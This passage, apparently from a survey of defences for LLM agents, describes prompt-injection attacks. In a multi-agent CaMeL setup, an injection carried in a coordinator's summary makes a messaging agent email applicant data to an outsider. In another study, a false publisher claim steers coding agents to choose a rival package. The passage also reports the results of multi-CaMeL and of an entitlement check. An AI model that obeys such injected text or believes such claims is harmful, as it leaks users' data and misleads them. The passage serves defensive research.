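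These rules can still allow harmful content in a permitted place. Wang and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policy for emails wouldn't stop an attacker from adding a phishing advertisement to a message that goes to the right person.

### Several agents at once

Information about who authorized an instruction can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's instructions included the summary, which contained an injection. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it read the injection as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider.

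Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. In tests on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately was therefore quite effective against these attacks, but not against one designed to cross between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the defense modestly reduced the number of tasks the strongest models completed and tended to reduce it more for weaker ones.

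### When a permitted source is wrong

Outside text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction or changing who is allowed to do what. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied coding agents that had to choose between two software packages. One publisher falsely claimed in its package's description that the other package was no longer maintained. This isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the claim isn't an instruction. Yet one undefended agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 tests. Across 13 other agents, the false claim succeeded in 51% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100%.

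The catalog's strong influence doesn't show whether the agent's choice was authorized here. The user asked for a package without naming one, so the catalog has to determine the choice whether or not its contents are honest. Checking the source of the package's description doesn't show this either, because the publisher is allowed to write it.

Louck and colleagues instead check whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim about that subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package abandoned. When they used this check to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. On the 13 other agents, removing the flagged sentences lowered the attack's success rate to 10%. The check doesn't cover false claims that publishers make about their own packages.
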